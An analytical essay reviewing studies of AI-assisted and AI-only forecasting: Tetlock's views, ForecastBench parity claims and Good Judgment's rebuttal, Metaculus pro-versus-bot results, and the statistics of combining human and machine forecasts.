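In most experiments with consultants, call-centre agents and other workers, AI had helped weaker performers more. But in forecasting, only skilled forecasters had gained from the predictions of SAGE, a pre-LLM system. Schoenegger and colleagues detected no difference in benefit between skilled and less skilled forecasters, and count this as evidence against the idea that AI favours the less skilled.

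The study's measure of skill barely picked out the better forecasters, so it was probably too weak to show much about who benefits from help. It used three yes-or-no questions, along with guesses about how other participants would answer them. One asked whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would occur anywhere in the world within about six weeks, which is close to certain. The team classed the top half of participants as higher-skill, but in the published analysis that half of the control group was not significantly more accurate on the main questions (a difference of 0.06, p = 0.23). In the first version, where the scores differ slightly, the higher-skill half was significantly more accurate, and the superforecasting assistant seemed to help it less, though not significantly so (p = 0.10).

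The team also found no significant difference in how much the assistants helped on easy and hard questions. A tenth of the control group had rated each question's difficulty, and they rated the refugee and hash rate questions hardest. Without the hash rate question, the refugee question is the only hard one. The noisy assistant helped significantly less on that question (p = 0.004), which is unsurprising because its own forecast was nearly six times the true figure.

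### What were the assistants compared with?

Everyone in the experiment had an AI model to consult, including the control group, which had DaVinci-003. Schoenegger and colleagues reasoned that people asked to talk to a chatbot might think harder about the questions than people who could rush through, so a control group with no chatbot might have made the assistants look better than they were. They also judged DaVinci-003 to be about as capable as the free chatbots of the time, and so unlikely to give the control group much of an advantage over people with no AI.

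The first reason is a good one, but the chosen control, DaVinci-003, was a weaker model than the assistants and was also instructed not to forecast. A fourth group using GPT-4-Turbo with the same instruction would have shown how much of the gain came from being given a numerical forecast. The authors acknowledge that their data cannot rule out that people would have forecast better with no LLM, though they think it unlikely.

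The study also lacked a group using GPT-4-Turbo without special instructions. When the superforecasting assistant beat the noisy one, good instructions may have helped or terrible instructions may have hurt. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, including Tetlock, supports the second explanation. It tested four LLMs on 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, using a plain control prompt and 37 variations on it. None of the 37 improved accuracy significantly. The best, which asked the models to reason in terms of frequencies, lowered the Brier score by 0.014, and a short "superforecaster" persona lowered it by 0.001.

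Two prompts made forecasts significantly less accurate. An instruction to use Bayesian reasoning, starting from a prior probability and updating it on evidence, raised the score by 0.030. An instruction to propose several answers, evaluate them and select one raised it by 0.033. Both prompts moved the models' forecasts further from 50%, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a prompt to think step by step moved them almost as far without hurting accuracy. In a second study, the team also tested combined prompts and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, and again no prompt reliably helped.

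These results concern the models' own accuracy, and a prompt could improve a model's advice without improving its forecasts. The persona was also much shorter than the prompt in the 2023 experiment. But the results make it doubtful that the ten commandments of superforecasting contributed much to the 24%.

### Experiments that include people without AI

Two studies from 2026 include the missing comparison, though both are far smaller than the 2023 experiment. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) put 78 people in Berkeley into 26 three-person teams. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 could use one of four LLMs. Ming does not say whether the teams were assigned at random. Each team discussed ten questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and each member then gave a separate forecast.

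People without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147. Ming sorted those with AI into three styles after observing how they worked:

| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the LLM's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the LLM to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the LLM | 9 | 0.038 |
| LLMs alone (average of four) | – | 0.055 |
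| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

Ming emphasises the nine people who reasoned back and forth with an LLM. They forecast better than any of the four LLMs alone, and scored higher for curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. In the comparison closest to the 2023 experiment, all 42 people with an LLM averaged about 0.136, barely better than the 0.147 of those without one and far worse than the LLMs alone.

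The differences between styles are hard to trust. Ming did not assign the styles, so the nine may have been good forecasters anyway, and teammates who discussed the questions are not independent cases. People who mostly adopted an LLM's answers scored 0.104, which is puzzling because even the weakest LLM did better alone, at 0.071. Ming excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which is impossible for a squared error and suggests a mistake in the data. Ming presents the work as a pilot and is preparing a preregistered replication.

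The other study, *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026), did randomize. Groups of four or five baseball fans discussed upcoming games in a chat room for four and a half minutes each. For every question, half the groups had an AI agent that followed the conversation, searched the web and posted relevant facts without recommending an answer. The groups switched conditions after each question, so the same people forecast both with and without the agent.

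When groups predicted which team would win and by how much, the agent reduced their error by 25% (p = 0.006). They picked the right winner 76% of the time with it and 60% without it. When they predicted whether the total number of runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line, the agent made no detectable difference, though its estimated effect was slightly harmful.

Most of the authors work for Unanimous AI, the company whose platform and agents they tested. The 58 group forecasts of winners in each condition covered only about 17 games, so a few lucky results could move several groups' scores at once. In a single analysis of both kinds of question, the agent's effect on picking winners was no longer significant (p = 0.073).

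Schumann and colleagues think the agent helped only with predicting winners because the fans knew too little about run totals to use its facts. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, the assistants seem to have helped most where people had no idea of the answer. The formats may explain the difference. The baseball groups chose among four options, which ruled out the wildly wrong numbers an assistant might otherwise prevent. The agent could also look up that day's news, which GPT-4-Turbo could not do for the Prolific participants.

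## What does Tetlock expect of people and AI forecasting together?

Tetlock and Gardner discussed people and machines forecasting together in *Superforecasting* (2015), long before the two 2024 studies. They begin with the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reported in 1954 that simple formulas predicted outcomes such as success in college better than well-informed experts did. Most of the two hundred or so later studies found the same, and the book advises using a well-validated formula wherever one exists. There usually wasn't one for the questions superforecasters answer. A computer could look up which two Russian leaders had traded jobs, but predicting whether two leaders would do so again required judging Vladimir Putin's intentions.

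Tetlock and Gardner thought machines were a long way from forecasting of that kind, and expected people to work with them in the meantime. Their model for this was "freestyle chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team and the person occasionally overrides the machine. Such teams could sometimes beat both people and computers playing alone. Tetlock and Gardner also raised the bleaker possibility that a supercomputer might one day trounce the superforecasters, and that people would then watch human forecasters only for entertainment.

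Tetlock had already tried overriding an algorithm, and it went badly. He described the attempt to the economist Tyler Cowen in *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox*, a March 2020 episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler. During a 2012 tournament, he could see the output of an algorithm that pooled his volunteers' forecasts and outperformed 99.8% of the volunteers. Instead of copying it, he adjusted the forecasts that looked too aggressive to him, and he finished in the middle of the superforecasters.

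By then he had also worked on IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where he was trying to combine the best of human and machine intelligence, according to 80,000 Hours' podcast notes. He told Cowen that hybrids weren't overrated, but that their value was "very domain specific" and the work was "trench warfare". He saw no evidence that machine intelligence was ready for questions like the course of the Syrian civil war, where base rates are hard to find.

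### What he said about the silicon crowd

Tetlock sounded much more enthusiastic when he discussed *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* with Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, in an undated article that other sites had reposted by January 2025. He called the result a paradigm shift in which AI was matching human expertise. That goes further than the study, which found no significant difference between twelve pooled LLMs and a tournament crowd on 31 questions. Later in the article he was more careful, describing the people in the comparison as educated and reasonably numerate but not elite, and superforecasters as a challenge LLMs had "yet to beat". Superforecasters had outperformed LLMs on ForecastBench.

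He also said that the work wasn't about "replacing humans". That is fair as a statement of purpose, but the study's main comparison tested whether an LLM crowd could forecast in place of a human one. The article recommends the method to organisations that don't want to rely solely on expensive human teams.

Tetlock claimed that "the best forecasts come when human intuition meets machine precision". Testing this would require comparing people alone, machines alone and the two together, but neither study includes all three. The silicon crowd preprint averages human and machine forecasts but does not report the human median's own score alongside them, and every participant in the randomized experiment had a chatbot. "Precision" is also an odd word for the machine's contribution, because the assistant whose own forecasts were too high on every question helped people about as much as the good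 one.

### The chess comparison

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of having a person involved in forecasting to be "a temporary phenomenon" if forecasting follows the same course as chess. They write that people played much better than computers before 1994 and much worse after 2004. In the decade between, a person working with a computer could make the key difference.

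In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner had used chess to make nearly the opposite point, holding up human–computer teams as a model. By the paper's dates, people had stopped giving such teams an advantage eleven years before the book was published.

A weaker partner can still help a stronger one by making different mistakes, so the fact that computers became much stronger than people at chess doesn't show that people had nothing left to add. Forecasting also differs from chess because a forecaster may know something the computer doesn't, whereas a chess player and a computer see the same board.

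### Tetlock in 2026

In June 2026 Tetlock spoke on a panel at a behavioral science conference. Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the host, quotes him as finding it strange to put so much effort into making people better forecasters when AI "may soon be very close to, or beyond, the best humans". The quoted remarks don't include his view of people and AI forecasting together. Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official, made the panel's plea for human judgment before consequential decisions.

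Tetlock's research suggests one reason for people to keep forecasting even if AI overtakes them. Harford notes that Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

There is no good evidence that the 2024 studies changed Tetlock's mind. He doesn't mention them in his reported remarks from June 2026, and by then he also had nearly two years of ForecastBench results to go on. *Superforecasting* had already raised the possibilities that machines would work with human forecasters and that they would beat them. Only the order of his views is clear. In 2020 he doubted that machines could handle geopolitical questions, by January 2025 he was promoting human–machine combinations, and by mid-2026 he thought AI might soon match or pass the best people.

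### The test against superforecasters

Tetlock co-wrote the original ForecastBench paper, but he isn't a named author of the updates that followed. One update, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025), gave superforecasters a Brier score of 0.081 and the best LLM, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101, where lower is better. The scores were adjusted for question difficulty because GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common. The median forecast of the general public had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. The best LLMs were improving by about 0.016 points a year, and a linear extrapolation had them matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

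Claims of parity came sooner. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reported that a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater had equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench. The system searches the news, reconciles several forecasts of the same event and then corrects them statistically for known biases.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. A test for a difference between the superforecasters and the leading system, from Cassi AI, gave p = 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. As with the silicon crowd, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

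Good Judgment published a rebuttal, *Not So Fast* (2026), eight days later. Good Judgment grew out of Tetlock's tournament research and sells superforecasters' predictions, so both sides have ties to him, but neither side's posts can be taken as his opinion. Good Judgment's main objection was that improving AI models were being compared with people who had forecast only once, in July 2024. The institute acknowledges this weakness and planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026.

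Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked "largely alone", without the teamwork and updating they normally rely on. They did have little chance to update their forecasts, but they could discuss one another's reasoning for about half the time, and the benchmark uses the median of their forecasts.

### The dispute over market questions

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute considers the second group, the market questions, the better test of judgment because many concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Good Judgment replied that some of these are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

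Good Judgment also complained about the copying of market prices. Forecasters see a recent market price with each question, and Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. The model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

An analyst posting as Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying would earn. On market questions, the difficulty adjustment subtracts the market's own Brier score on the day forecasts are due:

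adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

Someone who submitted that day's price would therefore score zero, and a negative score means beating the market. The price forecasters see is ten days older, and copying it would score about +0.008. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so their score relative to the market was −0.0173, compared with −0.0220 for Cassi's system.

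So copying can't fully explain Cassi's result unless Cassi was lucky or found better prices elsewhere. Luck is hard to rule out. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi and the superforecasters were both significantly better than the market, and Dominus argues that this test is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. But Cassi's score and the superforecasters' differ by only 0.005, and each is uncertain by more than 0.015 either way.

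The superforecasters saw the market prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. These questions tested how well both sides could improve a forecast that other people had already made.

### Professionals against bots

Each season, Metaculus has ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, which avoids comparing the bots with an old human baseline. In the scores below, collected from Metaculus and Wilson, zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals did better.

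| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for summer 2026, which implies the interval in the last row. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points per question is tiny, but the data are compatible with a modest lead for either side. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

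The human forecasters in these contests may also be using AI. Robert de Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. If Metaculus's professionals do so, these contests are closer to a comparison between people using AI and AI alone.

### Do people still add accuracy?

Parity doesn't settle whether people are still useful, because a blend of two equally good forecasts can beat both. Let *h* be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the human forecast, *m* that of the machine, and ρ the correlation between their errors. In a weighted average, the human forecast improves on the machine's when

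ρ < *m*/*h*

Suppose the human's typical error is 25% larger than the machine's, so that *m*/*h* is 0.8. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best blend gives the human forecast a weight of 29% and cuts the machine's mean squared error by 11%. If the correlation is 0.8, the best blend gives the human forecast no weight. People can therefore be less accurate than the machine and still improve the blend for a while, but as the machine becomes more accurate, their errors have to be less correlated with its errors.

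The same rule explains the small gain that Halawi and colleagues got in 2024 from combining the crowd's forecasts with those of their less accurate system. The crowd scored 0.149 and the system 0.179, so adding the system would help if the correlation between their errors was below about 0.91. The combined forecast scored 0.146, which implies a correlation of about 0.83.

All this assumes that someone knows how accurate the AI is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a person who knows their own accuracy but has only a rough idea of the AI's. They look for a rule that improves on the person's own forecast at every level of AI accuracy the person considers possible. If the person's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, such a rule exists as long as the AI's forecasts have some minimum relationship to the truth. If the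 errors are positively correlated, guaranteeing an improvement requires a more accurate AI, a less accurate person, or both. Byun and Wilder suggest that the person is then moving from partnership towards automation.

They then checked the correlation using 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench and GPT-5's answers to the same questions. The correlation was 0.963. Adding GPT-5's forecasts to the statistically corrected human forecasts left the error unchanged at 0.154.

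The data behind this apparent bad news for hybrids are suspicious. Before correction, the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, more than twice the error from always saying 50%, while the public's median on ForecastBench had scored 0.121. GPT-5 scored 0.451, and asking it to reason as a contrarian cut that to 0.216. The forecasts may have been scored against the wrong outcomes, which would explain why contrarian reasoning helped. Byun and Wilder's other dataset, predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, looks sounder. In that dataset, the correlation was 0.216 and combining the forecasts reduced the error by about 3%.

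A different approach is to bring in more people only when person and machine disagree. Berger (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, analyses a rule for yes-or-no decisions in which one person and an AI answer independently, and a second person breaks any tie. If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

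*p*² + 2*pq*(1 − *p*)

When people and AI are both right 70% of the time, the rule is right 78.4% of the time. A majority vote of three people does equally well, but the rule needs only 1.42 people on average. Once the AI's accuracy passes about 84%, the rule does worse than the AI alone. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, for example, the rule is right 86.8% of the time. This is the same pattern as in chess. It happens because the rule gives people the deciding vote however accurate the AI becomes, whereas a weighted average could give them less weight.

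Good Judgment states in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters plus AI. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, expects people to keep an edge where data are sparse and conditions are changing. In *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, Gardner suspects that Hatch is right and adds that he and Tetlock ended *Superforecasting* with much the same expectation. But neither of Good Judgment's posts reports a test of superforecasters with AI against AI alone, which is needed to support its claim.

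De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thought in 2025 that LLMs couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now suspects that much of what people call judgment is a shortcut for analysis they don't have time to do. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. If he is right, many questions that seem to lack data only require tedious research, and the set of questions on which Hatch expects people to do better is smaller than it seems.

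People may have more to offer on questions that the benchmarks leave out. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists several kinds of question on which its ability is uncertain. One is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

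Causal questions are harder still, because a bad economy might both lead voters to elect the Democrats and precede a crash. The institute is studying them with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Byun and Wilder's theory also covers these situations, since nobody yet has a good record of the AI's accuracy in them.

The last item on Alexander's list is AI progress itself, where human and AI forecasters have made the same mistake. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2026. In the summer of that year, both groups had given this only a 5% chance of happening by the end of the year, so averaging their forecasts would still have given 5%.
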